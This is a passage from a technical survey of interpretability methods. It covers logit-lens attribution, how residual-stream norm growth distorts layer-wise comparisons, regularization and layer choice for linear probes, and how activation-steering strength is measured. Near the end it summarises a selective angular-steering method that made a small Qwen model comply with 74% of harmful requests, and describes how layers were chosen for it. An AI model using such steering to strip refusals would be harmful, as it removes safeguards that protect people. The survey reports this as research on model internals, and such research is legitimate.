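Here w(y) is the token's row of the output matrix, multiplied by the final gains. This method, direct logit attribution, divides every write by the size of the final stream. Another approach applies the logit lens at successive layers and credits each block with the change across it. According to *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), the logit lens uses partial sums and normalizes each one separately, while direct logit attribution uses the individual terms.

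The two methods can disagree about whether a block helped or hurt. Suppose the starting vector has length 4 and is at right angles to w(y), which has length 1. Block 1 writes a vector of length 3 along w(y), so the stream has length 5. Block 2 writes a vector of length 12 at right angles to both earlier vectors, so the stream has length 13. For simplicity, the table divides by length instead of root mean square.

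| Part of the stream | Share of the final logit, divided by the final length | Change in the logit lens, divided by each layer's own length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | 0 | 0 |
| Block 1 | 0.23 | +0.60 |
| Block 2 | 0 | −0.37 |
| Total | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Block 2 lengthened the residual stream in a direction unrelated to the token, which shrank every existing logit by the same proportion. On a logit-lens curve, this looks like suppression of the answer, even though the block added nothing for or against that token.

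Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, split the effect of a small change Δ to a stream x into two terms:

Δlogit(y) ≈ (Δ · w(y)) / ‖x‖ − (x̂ · Δ)(x̂ · w(y)) / ‖x‖

Here x̂ is x divided by its length. The first term is positive if the change points toward the token. The second corrects for the change in the stream's length. If Δ is parallel to x, the terms cancel, since rescaling x does not affect the normalized result.

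For block 2 in the example, both terms are 0, although the logit fell by 0.37. The approximation misses this because a perpendicular write lengthens the stream only in proportion to its squared relative size r. Zhang and Lin therefore use the exact factor for this case:

new logit = old logit / √(1 + r²)

The loss is 0.5% for a write 10% as long as the stream and 4% for one 30% as long. Block 2's write is 2.4 times as long as the stream it joins, and the loss there is 62%.

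Chlenski and colleagues give an exact split for changes of any size. If an intervention changes the final stream from h to h′, and f is the number by which the normalizer divides, then:

h/f(h) − h′/f(h′) = (h − h′)/f(h) + h′ · (f(h′) − f(h)) / (f(h)f(h′))

The first part is the direct effect, and the second is the indirect effect, which comes from the changed divisor. In the example, removing block 2's write from the final stream has no direct effect on the token and an indirect effect of −0.37.

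### Whether the shrinkage matters in real models

When researchers compare two prompts at the same layer, the changed divisor usually has little effect. Chlenski and colleagues removed single sentences from prompts for yes-or-no questions and found only small indirect effects in the open models they examined. Small effects are expected if norms at a given layer vary by only a few percent, as in Guda's measurements.

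Zhang and Lin tested whether shrinkage explains why a model changes a correct answer. They added false claims to multiple-choice questions and kept the cases where the model switched to the false answer. The norm ratio in the table is the residual stream's norm without the false claim divided by its norm with it.

| Model | Norm ratio | Cosine of the change with the correct token's direction |
|---|---|---|
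| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.978 | −0.060 |
| Qwen-3-4B | about 1.01 | −0.115 |
| GLM-4-9B | about 1.06 | −0.146 |

In Llama, the increase in the residual stream's norm would lower logits by only about 2%. In the other models, the norm decreased slightly, which would raise them. But the correct token's logit often fell from strongly positive to near zero or below, so norm growth cannot be the main cause.

Zhang and Lin instead attribute the fall to "orthogonal interference", because the cosines are close to 0. This name is misleading, because an exactly orthogonal change barely affects the correct token's logit if the norm hardly changes. The small negative cosines must therefore account for the fall. They are not negligible in such a large space, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. Zhang and Lin's regression supports this reading, since the alignment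 explained 90% of the variation in the logit's fall in Qwen and 87% in GLM.

Shrinkage matters much more when researchers compare layers, because the norm can grow many times over with depth. If the norm grows 4.5% per layer through writes unrelated to a token, that token's logit-lens score falls by 4.3% per layer. A decline is evidence of active suppression only if it is larger than norm growth alone would cause.

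Dividing by the final norm avoids this problem and is the better choice for assigning direct credit, but it tends to favor late blocks because their writes often have larger norms. It also gives an early block no credit for information that later blocks use to write the answer. Dividing by each layer's own norm is appropriate for finding what the model would predict if the remaining blocks wrote nothing.

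Neither method measures how much the model depends on a component. In Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri replaced activations at layer 39 with those from a passage in another language, separately for the whole residual stream, the attention block's output and one attention head. The three replacements raised the new language's score under the Jacobian lens by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

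### How the choice of score moves the peak

Even with the same activations, lens and normalization, a curve depends on which property of the lens's output the researcher plots. Mazaheri's percentile score peaked at layer 26 and the logarithmic score at layer 41, and their depth profiles had a correlation of only 0.581.

The reason is that the scores reward different improvements. With 248,320 tokens in the vocabulary, two changes in rank compare as follows:

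| Change in rank | Gain in percentile score | Gain in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| From 100,000 to 10,000 | 0.36 | 1 |
| From 1,000 to 1 | 0.004 | 3 |

The percentile score peaks at the layers where the concept rises above most of the vocabulary, while the logarithmic score peaks where the concept approaches the top rank. On the task that required the concept, 92% of the percentile scores between layers 40 and 44 were already above 0.999, so they had almost no room to increase.

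The choice of score affects conclusions about where information moves. Mazaheri replaced activations at various depths and measured the concept's score a few layers later. He divided the effect at layer 39 by the largest effect at any shallower depth outside the band he was studying. Across four ways of pairing the prompts, this ratio was 25 to 38 with the logarithmic score and 52 to 63 with a score based on log-probabilities. With the percentile score, it was 1.1 to 2.7 and could not be distinguished from 1.

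In this case, a test that does not use the lens gives a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. That score peaks among the layers where replacing activations changed the model's answers, while the percentile score peaks well before them. Without such a test, a peak that appears under only one score is weak evidence about where the model computes something.

### When the logit lens and the tuned lens agree

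Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether rare tokens converge later only because the logit lens is badly aligned with earlier layers. They trained tuned lenses for the same five Pythia models and again measured the gap in convergence between rare and very common tokens, as a share of each model's depth.

| Model | Gap with the logit lens | Gap with the tuned lens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.83 |
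| Pythia-160M | 0.076 | 0.055 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.151 | 0.152 | 1.01 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.111 | 0.138 | 1.25 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.277 | 0.209 | 0.76 |

Rare tokens converged later in every model with both lenses, and the models ranked in the same order by the size of the delay. Switching lenses changed that size by up to about a quarter, so it is less certain than the existence of the delay.

The tuned lenses had only 500 training steps on random token sequences, so they may fit the copying task poorly. Both lenses could also be biased toward common tokens, which would make it harder for a rare token to rank first. Subtracting each token's average lens score over unrelated prompts would help test this.

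Other comparisons show larger differences. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used a lens to score how readable several kinds of facts are at each layer. For geography at layer 22 of a Gemma model, the score was 0.260 with the logit lens and 0.698 with the tuned lens. The tuned lens generally made facts readable at earlier layers. It may be correcting a real misalignment, or it may be predicting the likely answer from early clues, as in the "Mars" example.

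At the last layer of a Qwen model, the geography score was 0.002 with the logit lens and 0.576 with the tuned lens. Such a large difference is surprising because a correctly applied logit lens returns the model's own output at the last layer. One possible cause is that the software had already applied the final normalization, as with the last point on GPT-2's similarity curves, and the logit lens applied the gains a second time. A tuned lens could learn to undo this. Comparing the lens's output at the last layer with the model's actual output is a quick way to catch such errors.

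### Models on which the logit lens fails

The logit lens gives no useful curve on some models. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that Belrose and colleagues found it failed completely on BLOOM and OPT, two families of open language models from 2022. An unreadable early layer in these models therefore isn't evidence that the layer lacks a prediction. The tuned lens is an alternative, but it is less suitable for finding intermediate steps because it can skip ahead.

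Post-norm models need a different method because each later normalization would change the stream even if the blocks added nothing to it. Belrose and colleagues left the 350-million-parameter OPT model out of their comparison for this reason. For Leela, which is also post-norm, Sandmann and colleagues set the outputs of all later blocks to zero but kept the later normalizations, without their biases. This preserves the meaning of the logit lens as the output of a network whose later blocks add nothing. However, an early activation passes through more sets of gains than a late one, so part of the difference between layers can come from the gains alone.

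## Linear probe accuracy by layer

A linear probe is trained separately at each layer, whereas a lens applies the model's own output matrix at every layer. The probe's weights can adjust to each layer's scale, so norm growth need not affect its accuracy. Norm growth can affect accuracy when a researcher uses the same penalty, learning rate or threshold at every layer.

### How scale changes the penalty

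A linear probe predicts a property y from an activation h as w·h + b. If every activation in a layer becomes s times longer, dividing w by s gives the same predictions. A fully trained probe with no weight penalty is therefore equally accurate at any scale.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on squared weights. It chooses w and b to minimize:

(1/N) Σ (w·hᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Suppose the activations become shᵢ, and let u = sw. The probe's predictions are then u·hᵢ + b, and the quantity to minimize is:

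(1/N) Σ (u·hᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + (λ/s²)‖u‖²

Multiplying the activations by s is equivalent to dividing the penalty λ by s². If the norm grows fivefold between two layers, the same λ is 25 times weaker at the later one. The same is true of logistic regression with a squared-weight penalty.

The ridge penalty shrinks weights more along principal components with lower variance. Along a component with variance v, ridge regression keeps a fraction v / (v + λ) of the unpenalized weight. The table uses λ = 1.

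| Variance before scaling | Share of the weight kept | Share kept when activations are 5 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 20% |

With a fixed regularization penalty, a probe trained on activations with larger norms can use directions that a probe trained on smaller ones almost ignores. This improves accuracy if those directions carry the property and reduces it if they mostly let the probe fit noise, so the penalty can make accuracy either rise or fall across layers.

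*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains logistic regression probes on the difference between successive layers, with the same penalty setting λ at each layer. Unless the activations were first put on a common scale, the penalty is weaker at layers where this difference has a larger norm.

Choosing the penalty separately at each layer, on held-out data, solves the problem if the range of candidates is wide enough. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the candidates to each layer's scale, multiplying them by the variance along the layer's top principal component, which grows by s² when the activations grow by s. A dominant coordinate can still distort this scaling. If one coordinate has 10,000 times the variance of the others, a candidate of 0.0001 halves the weights on the other coordinates, but without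 the dominant coordinate the same candidate barely shrinks them.

In one study, linear probes predicted how often a token occurred in a list of 256 items, using activations from 37 points in the residual stream of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At the output of the first block, accuracy was 63.3% without a regularization penalty, peaked at 67.1% with a weak one, and fell below 50% with stronger ones. Changing the penalty alone can therefore change accuracy by more than it varies across layers in many probing results.

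### Learning rates and early stopping

A probe without a penalty still depends on scale if training stops early. For plain gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with learning rate η and weights that start at zero, the share of the final weight learned after t steps is:

1 − (1 − ηv)ᵗ

If ηv is 0.01, the probe learns 39% of the weight in 50 steps. With activations five times longer, ηv is 0.25 and the probe learns nearly all of it. At 15 times the original length, ηv is 2.25 and training diverges, because each step overshoots the correct weight by more than the error before the step.

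Many researchers use Adam, an optimizer that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, regardless of gradient size. Activations that are s times longer need weights that are s times smaller, so a fixed learning rate is in effect s times larger, rather than s² times larger as with plain gradient descent. Vigneaux and colleagues used Adam with the same initial learning rate at every checkpoint. They cut the rate tenfold when the loss on held-out sentences stopped improving, and kept the probe with the lowest held-out loss. This makes their results less sensitive to the initial rate, although their limit of 40 passes through the data could still matter at checkpoints with short activations.

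Nearest-neighbor probes have no weights to train. They label an activation using the labeled examples closest to it, and multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same constant doesn't change which examples are closest. Dividing each token's activation by its own norm can. For example, (1, 1) is closer to (1, 0) than (3, 0) is, but after the division (3, 0) becomes identical to (1, 0).

### Fixed thresholds and fixed noise

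A fixed threshold on a raw score is more vulnerable to norm growth. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and measured how far the training moved the residual stream along a chosen direction. This score is a length, so it can grow with the stream's norm even if the direction's share of the stream stays the same. A fixed threshold could then make the preference seem to appear partway through the network. When Vo and colleagues compared generations of models, they divided each score by that of the original owl-trained model at the same layer, which cancels the scale.

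*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones in OLMo-2 1B, then added random noise to the activations until accuracy fell below 60%. Late layers tolerated far more noise than early ones. However, the paper also found that the typical size of an activation coordinate grew about eightfold with depth, so the same amount of noise was much smaller relative to the activations in late layers.

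He repeated the test after scaling each layer's activations to the same root mean square.

| Measurement | Raw activations | Scaled activations |
|---|---|---|
| Noise tolerance of late layers relative to early ones, at training step 36,000 | 7.1 times | About 2 times |
| Mean noise tolerance, from step 4,000 to step 36,000 | Fell from 18.3 to 4.7 | Rose from 13.8 to 15.0 |

Scale therefore accounted for most of the difference between layers and for the apparent decline during training. Reblitz-Richardson cautions that the remaining twofold difference may reflect how unevenly the variance is spread across directions, which scaling does not change.

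Scale can also differ between models at the same layer. After fine-tuning on repeated moral statements, the model tolerated less noise than after fine-tuning on stories, but its activations were also about 10% smaller. Adjusting for scale reduced the story-trained model's relative advantage from 42% to 28%, so scale accounted for about a third of it. Reblitz-Richardson reports about two-thirds, but that figure compares differences in two different units.

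### Probes on raw and normalized activations

Dividing each token's vector by its own norm, unlike dividing the whole layer by a constant, deletes any information held only in the norm. If a model represented the number n as n times a fixed vector, all numbers would have the same vector after division.

Information in an activation's length can survive normalization as an angle, though, if the activation also has a fixed component. Shaffy and colleagues analyze a small attention model whose activation points in the direction of A + nC, where A and C are fixed vectors and n is the count. If A and C are perpendicular and C is a tenth as long as A, the activation's angle from A is 6° for n = 1, 45° for n = 10 and 63° for n = 20. The count is still readable after normalization, but larger counts are closer together in angle.

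Vigneaux and colleagues found that normalization hardly changed syntax probe scores in GPT-2 except at the deepest checkpoints, and the average change was −0.005. Scores peaked at checkpoint 16, just after the eighth attention block, without normalization and at checkpoint 15 with it.

The difference between the peaks, 0.7755 and 0.7741, is about 47 of the 33,686 evaluation edges. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe per checkpoint, so the difference could easily be noise. The larger gaps at the end may arise because token norms help a probe there, or because the fixed training settings suit one scale better than the other. Dividing each checkpoint by a single constant would separate these explanations, because it changes the scale but keeps the relative differences between tokens.

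Tests on newer models gave similar results. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes for truthfulness, toxicity and two sets of sentiment labels in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each probe took as input the raw activation, the activation scaled to length 1, or the norm alone. The table shows four models on one sentiment dataset. The second column gives the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean, measured at the last prompt token three-quarters of the way through the network.

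| Model | Spread of norms | Raw | Length 1 | Norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.0% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.2% | 91.5% | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.8% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 45.2% |

Across all models and datasets, the accuracy of raw and normalized probes differed by less than one percentage point, and probes using the norm alone never exceeded 58%. Normalization had little effect in the Llama and Qwen models partly because their norms vary so little that dividing by them barely changes the data. Gemma is a stronger test because its norms vary widely, and normalization still made no real difference there.

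The spread across all prompt tokens is far larger, from 100% to 479% depending on the model, mainly because of the first positions. When activations are averaged over a prompt, a position 0 with a norm of 3,000 contributes a vector of length 300 to the average for a 10-token prompt and 150 for a 20-token prompt. A probe trained on these averages could therefore base its predictions partly on prompt length. Excluding position 0 from the average avoids this.

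Normalized activations can be the better choice. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) recommends a normalized activation 60% of the way through a language model as a default, and reports that it improves performance in most evaluations. Normalization cannot add information about a token, so any benefit must come from making the information easier for a probe to learn.

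### Moving a probe to another layer

A probe trained at one layer and tested at another shows whether both layers represent a property in the same way. Scale matters in this test even without a regularization penalty, because the probe's weights and threshold are fixed after training. Suppose a probe computes w·h − 5 and labels positive results "true". If w·h is 4 for false statements and 6 for true ones, every label is correct. At a layer where the activations are twice as long, the values are 8 and 12, so the probe labels every statement "true", even though a threshold of 10 would still separate the two groups. Standardizing each layer with its own mean and standard deviation prevents this error.

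Scoring probes by correlation avoids the norm growth confound, because correlation ignores any constant factor or shift in the predictions. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) trains ridge probes to predict how strongly a model prefers one task over others, and scores them by correlation. If a probe scored this way fails when applied to another layer, neither overall norm growth nor a changing offset can explain the failure. The relevant direction may have changed, or a coordinate with a small weight may have become large enough to dominate the predictions.

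The same issue arises between models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies a base model's probe to its successors at the same layer and keeps the base model's standardization. Differences in scale or offset between the models can therefore lower the probe's accuracy, so this test is stricter than one that standardizes each model separately.

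### Properties readable from the words themselves

Normalization does not help when a probe identifies words instead of the property under study. A part-of-speech probe can do well by memorizing that "dog" is usually a noun. Probes on early layers may then score highly because those layers preserve word identity, not because they represent grammar.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to test whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation or the probe's ability to memorize. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on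 the second, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective.

Reblitz-Richardson found that a classifier using only word counts reached 86% on his original moral sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", so high probe accuracy on them is weak evidence that the activations represent moral meaning. He then wrote pairs whose meaning depends more on context, such as lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them. When he trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth that shared almost no clue words with them, the probe reached 84.8% and the word-count classifier 59.8%. This is good evidence that the activations contain more than word identity.

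Gilg and colleagues' probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones by default, but 1.15 points above them when the prompt gave the model an evil persona. Their baseline, a probe on a separate text-embedding model, ranked harmful tasks lower in both cases, so the reversal probably does not come from the text's content alone.

### Probe capacity

A more flexible probe can learn more from the same activations, so comparing a linear probe at one layer with a neural network at another would confound the effect of the layer with that of the probe. Capacity can differ even between linear probes of the same size. With ridge regression, the effective number of adjustable weights is Σ vⱼ / (vⱼ + λ), where vⱼ is the variance of the activations along principal component j and λ is the strength of the penalty. For 100 components with variance 1 and λ = 1, this number is 50, but it rises to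 96 if the activations are five times longer and λ stays the same.

Voita and Titov proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). In one version, they train a probe on a small part of the data, use its probabilities to encode the labels of the next part, then add that part to the training data and repeat. A label takes 1 bit to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 50%, and 0.15 bits if the probability is 90%. The total code is therefore short for a property that is easy to learn. They found code length more informative and stable than accuracy.

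Description length doesn't remove the scale confound, however. It is shorter when a probe learns faster, and a probe with a fixed learning rate or penalty may learn faster at a layer where activations have larger norms.

Accuracy curves for different properties are also not directly comparable, because guessing is easier with fewer possible answers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) corrects accuracy a for the chance level c with (a − c) / (1 − c). An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 with two classes and 0.56 with eleven. For a single property, the correction changes the height of the layer-wise curve but not the layer where it peaks.

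### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often report the layer with the highest accuracy, which tends to overstate that layer's accuracy and how much it differs from the others. Suppose 20 layers all have a true accuracy of 75% and the test set has 100 examples, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 83% on average, and chance would determine which layer it was. In practice the layers share the same test examples, so their errors are correlated and the overstatement is smaller.

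The best layer for a probe can vary widely with the training data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* held out one group of prompts at a time and used the rest to choose the best layer. Across eight splits, the choice ranged from layer 12 to 23 in one model family and from 27 to 45 in another. The paper also repeated the analysis with one fixed layer per family as a check. Reblitz-Richardson also found that the peak layer in a 7-billion-parameter model was unstable across random seeds.

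The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and measure accuracy on another. Shaffy and colleagues chose the layer and the penalty together on validation prompts, then evaluated the result once on new prompts. They selected the first block with all three random seeds, which makes that location more credible than a peak from a single run.

Training probes on shuffled labels shows how well they can do by chance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had only 100 examples for probes with 8,192 inputs, so the probes had enough freedom to fit any labels perfectly. It chose the regularization penalty by cross-validation inside each training set and repeated the whole procedure on shuffled labels 200 times per layer. But testing each layer separately does not account for choosing the best one. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is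 64%. The peak accuracy should instead be compared with the highest accuracy across all layers in each shuffle.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) applied several of these controls to 17 models from five families. They trained ridge probes to predict the latitude and longitude of 45 cities from the activation at the city's name, and selected the layer and penalty by held-out performance. The probes explained roughly 43% to 68% of the variance in every model, and almost none after the labels were shuffled.

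This is strong evidence that the activations contain geographic information, but weaker evidence about where the model computes it. A city's name alone can be a clue to its region, because names often reflect the local language, and shuffling the labels does not control for this. A baseline trained on the input embeddings would show how much the later layers add. The sample is also too small to rank models or layers finely, since each of the five test sets has only nine cities.

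## Steering strength and the choice of steering layer

A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests this, and researchers often repeat the test at every layer to find where a behavior is easiest to control. The answer depends on how they scale the steering vector at each layer, because adding a vector of a given length changes the direction of a long residual stream vector less than that of a short one.

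### Contrastive activation addition and the layer sweep

Many steering studies use contrastive activation addition (CAA), introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The researcher collects pairs of examples that differ in one behavior, such as the same request followed by a refusal and by a helpful answer. At layer l, the steering vector is the average difference between their activations:

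v(l) = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ(l) − h⁻ᵢ(l))

The researcher then adds αv(l) to the stream at every token position after the prompt. The coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behavior. An older method, activation addition, computes the activation difference from a single pair of prompts and adds it only at the first token position.

In a layer sweep, the researcher computes a separate vector at each layer and adds it at that layer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) did this for refusal at every layer of three Llama 2 models. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) varied the strength from −1 to +1 at each layer, picked the layer where this changed the behavior most, and then tried smaller steps in strength only at that layer.

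Steering often works best at middle layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It compared steering coefficients of α = 1 and α = −1 at every layer, then tried nine coefficients between −2 and 2 in the nine layers around the best one.

| Model | Layers | Best layer, depending on the behavior | Share of depth |
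|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11 to 13 | 35% to 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12 to 16 | 39% to 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13 to 15 | 42% to 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17 to 19 | 63% to 70% |

The best steering layer also varies between inputs. *Where to Steer* (2026) found that this layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the usual fixed choice in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Using the best layer for each input improved steering by 55% on average. As with choosing the best layer for a probe, some of this gain is probably luck.

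### How a fixed coefficient can create a peak

If the residual stream has a norm of 100 at layer 5 and the norm grows by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT-2 XL, it reaches 488 at layer 41. Adding a steering vector of norm 20 at right angles to the stream then turns the stream by 11° at layer 5 but only about 2° at layer 41.

This difference can produce a peak even if all layers are equally easy to steer. Too weak a vector has little effect, and too strong a vector disrupts the model. If steering works best when the vector is 10% as long as the stream, a sweep with a vector of constant length peaks wherever the stream happens to be ten times as long as the vector:

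| Length of the added vector | Norm of the stream at the peak | Apparent best layer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120 | 9 |
| 20 | 200 | 21 |
| 30 | 300 | 30 |
| 45 | 450 | 39 |

A simple check is to repeat the layer sweep with a larger steering coefficient. If the peak moves deeper, the residual stream norm at least partly determines its location.

*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the same steering coefficients at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. Later layers generally gave better results on a multiple-choice test, and large coefficients lowered accuracy most in early layers. The paper attributes the difference to norm growth.

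CAA is less vulnerable if the researcher keeps the measured length of v(l). If all activations at a layer double in length, the difference between them doubles too, so the relative steering strength stays the same. The length of Raj's vectors scaled with the layer, so norm growth alone cannot explain the peaks he found. His sweep could still favor some layers, because the class difference may be a larger fraction of the stream at some depths than at others.

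### Units of steering strength

Researchers express steering strength in several units, each of which holds a different quantity constant across layers. In the table, v̂ is the steering vector divided by its length.

| Unit | Vector added | Equal across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | αv̂ | Length of the added vector |
| Multiple of the class difference | αv(l) | Shift compared with the measured difference |
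| Fraction of the stream's norm | c‖h‖v̂ | Relative steering strength |
| Rotation angle | Whatever produces the chosen angle | Angle |
| Matched effect | v̂, scaled until outputs or test scores change by a set amount | Side effects on the model |

Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, had to choose between two of these units. He used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and text, to judge from photographs whether buildings were safe after an earthquake. The model missed most unsafe buildings, so Zhou steered it with a "fear" vector, the average activation for frightening scenes minus the average for neutral ones.

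At layers 22 to 24, the stream's norm ranged from about 244 to 391, and the length of the class difference from 33 to 59. A coefficient of 1 in stream-norm units would have added a vector about seven times as long as the measured difference. Zhou used the class difference as his unit, but adding a full difference still lowered balanced accuracy on a separate emotion task from 61% to 34%. Half a difference, or about 7% of the stream's norm at each of the three layers, left the model usable. At that strength, the share of unsafe buildings it flagged rose from 27.0% to 75.7%, while a random vector of the same length had no significant effect. The steered model was more likely to call a building unsafe, but it was no better at telling safe and unsafe buildings apart.

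The stream's norm is a reasonable unit in itself, since a coefficient of 0.07 would have added nearly the same vector. The two units stay nearly proportional over these three layers. If the layer with the smallest norm also has the smallest class difference, and the layer with the largest norm has the largest, the class difference is 14% of the norm at one end of the range and 15% at the other. A raw length of 20 would be 8% of the smallest norm and 5% of the largest.

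Raw coefficients are also hard to compare between models. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used coefficients of 40 to 60 at layer 10 of a Qwen model whose residual stream had a norm of about 430, so the coefficients were 9% to 14% of the norm. It reports that without 4-bit compression of the weights the norm is about 50, so a coefficient of 7 would be equivalent. This gap is surprisingly large, because compressed weights are supposed to approximate the originals. A few tokens with massive activations in one of the averages could also cause the gap.

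Tokens with extreme norms can distort any steering strength based on an average norm. In the earlier example, position 0 raises the mean norm from 25 to about 55, so a vector set to 10% of the mean norm is about 22% as long as an ordinary token's activation. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reduces this problem by averaging only over the image tokens it steers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by multiplying the vector by each token's own norm.

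*Look Before You Steer* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse absolute and relative strength. In a 2-billion-parameter model, steering worked in earlier layers but failed at layer 24. The paper attributes the failure to the stream's norm, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so that the same coefficient produced a change about 2.5 times as large. On that account, though, the relative strength was unchanged, because the stream was also about 2.5 times as long. Steering may instead have failed because layer 24 is 92% of the way through the network, which leaves few later layers to process the change.

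Relative strength also leaves out how many tokens and layers a researcher steers. Zhou added his vector at a relative strength of 7%, at three layers throughout the prompt and the answer. *Rule vs. Consequence* used 14% but steered only one layer at the last prompt token, so its intervention was not necessarily stronger overall.

### What happens as the coefficient grows

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, developed a theory of how a model's output changes with α. It begins with a simplified model that converts an activation directly into logits, without normalization, and has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. They define a token's log-odds M(z) as its average log-probability in contexts that express the target concept, minus its average log-probability in contexts that do not. Steering then changes the token's probability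 p(z) to:

p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′))

A token gains probability as long as its log-odds are above the average for the current distribution. That average rises with α and eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest log-odds. Most tokens related to the concept therefore become more likely at first and less likely later, like the middle token in this example:

| α | Token with M = 2 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = 0 |
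|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

The theory also predicts that the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steering strength α increases. The model's loss rises with α² near α = 0, because the unsteered model already has the lowest possible loss and a small push in either direction raises it.

In a real transformer, normalization limits the effect of very large coefficients. Later blocks receive a normalized stream, so their writes stay bounded while αv keeps growing. Eventually the steering vector outweighs everything else, and the logits approach:

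W_U · norm(v)

The prompt no longer influences the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts, such as joy and evil. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as expected, and the loss was U-shaped near zero and flat at large coefficients. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped, except in some cases where the output became mostly punctuation.

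When the steering coefficient is very large, steering approaches applying the logit lens to the steering vector. A layer sweep near that limit therefore mainly measures how well each layer's vector aligns with the output vocabulary. At α = 200, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that vectors from middle and late layers produced top tokens more closely related to the concept. This result may partly reflect how poorly the logit lens fits early layers, so it is weak evidence about where steering works best at ordinary strengths.

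### Separating angle from norm

Adding a steering vector usually changes both the direction and the norm of the residual stream. *Angular Steering* (2025) instead rotates the stream within a plane that contains the steering direction. The rotation angle has the same geometric meaning at every layer, regardless of the stream's norm.

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, claim that the usual implementation of this method fails to preserve the norm. If p is the part of h inside the plane and u(θ) is a unit vector in the plane at angle θ, the formula they analyze is:

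h′ = h − p + ‖p‖u(θ)

This formula preserves the norm because the part outside the plane, h − p, is perpendicular to u(θ), so ‖h′‖² = ‖h − p‖² + ‖p‖² = ‖h‖². The two methods differ instead in what θ means. Angular steering moves every token to the same angle θ, while Dang and Ngo's method turns every token by θ from its own starting angle. For example, if p is (3, 4), which has length 5, and θ is 0, angular steering gives (5, 0) and Dang and Ngo's method leaves p unchanged.

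Dang and Ngo also steer only at layers where the average projections of harmful and harmless prompts onto the steering direction have opposite signs. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, their method made the model comply with 74.0% of harmful requests, compared with 13.5% for standard angular steering. Both formulas preserve the norm, so the improvement probably comes from the different meaning of the angle or from the choice of layers.

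Their rule for choosing layers is unaffected by scale but depends on the offset. A layer with average projections of 3 and −1 qualifies for steering. If all tokens at that layer were shifted by another 2 along the direction, the averages would be 5 and 1 and the layer would no longer qualify, although the two classes would still be just as far apart.

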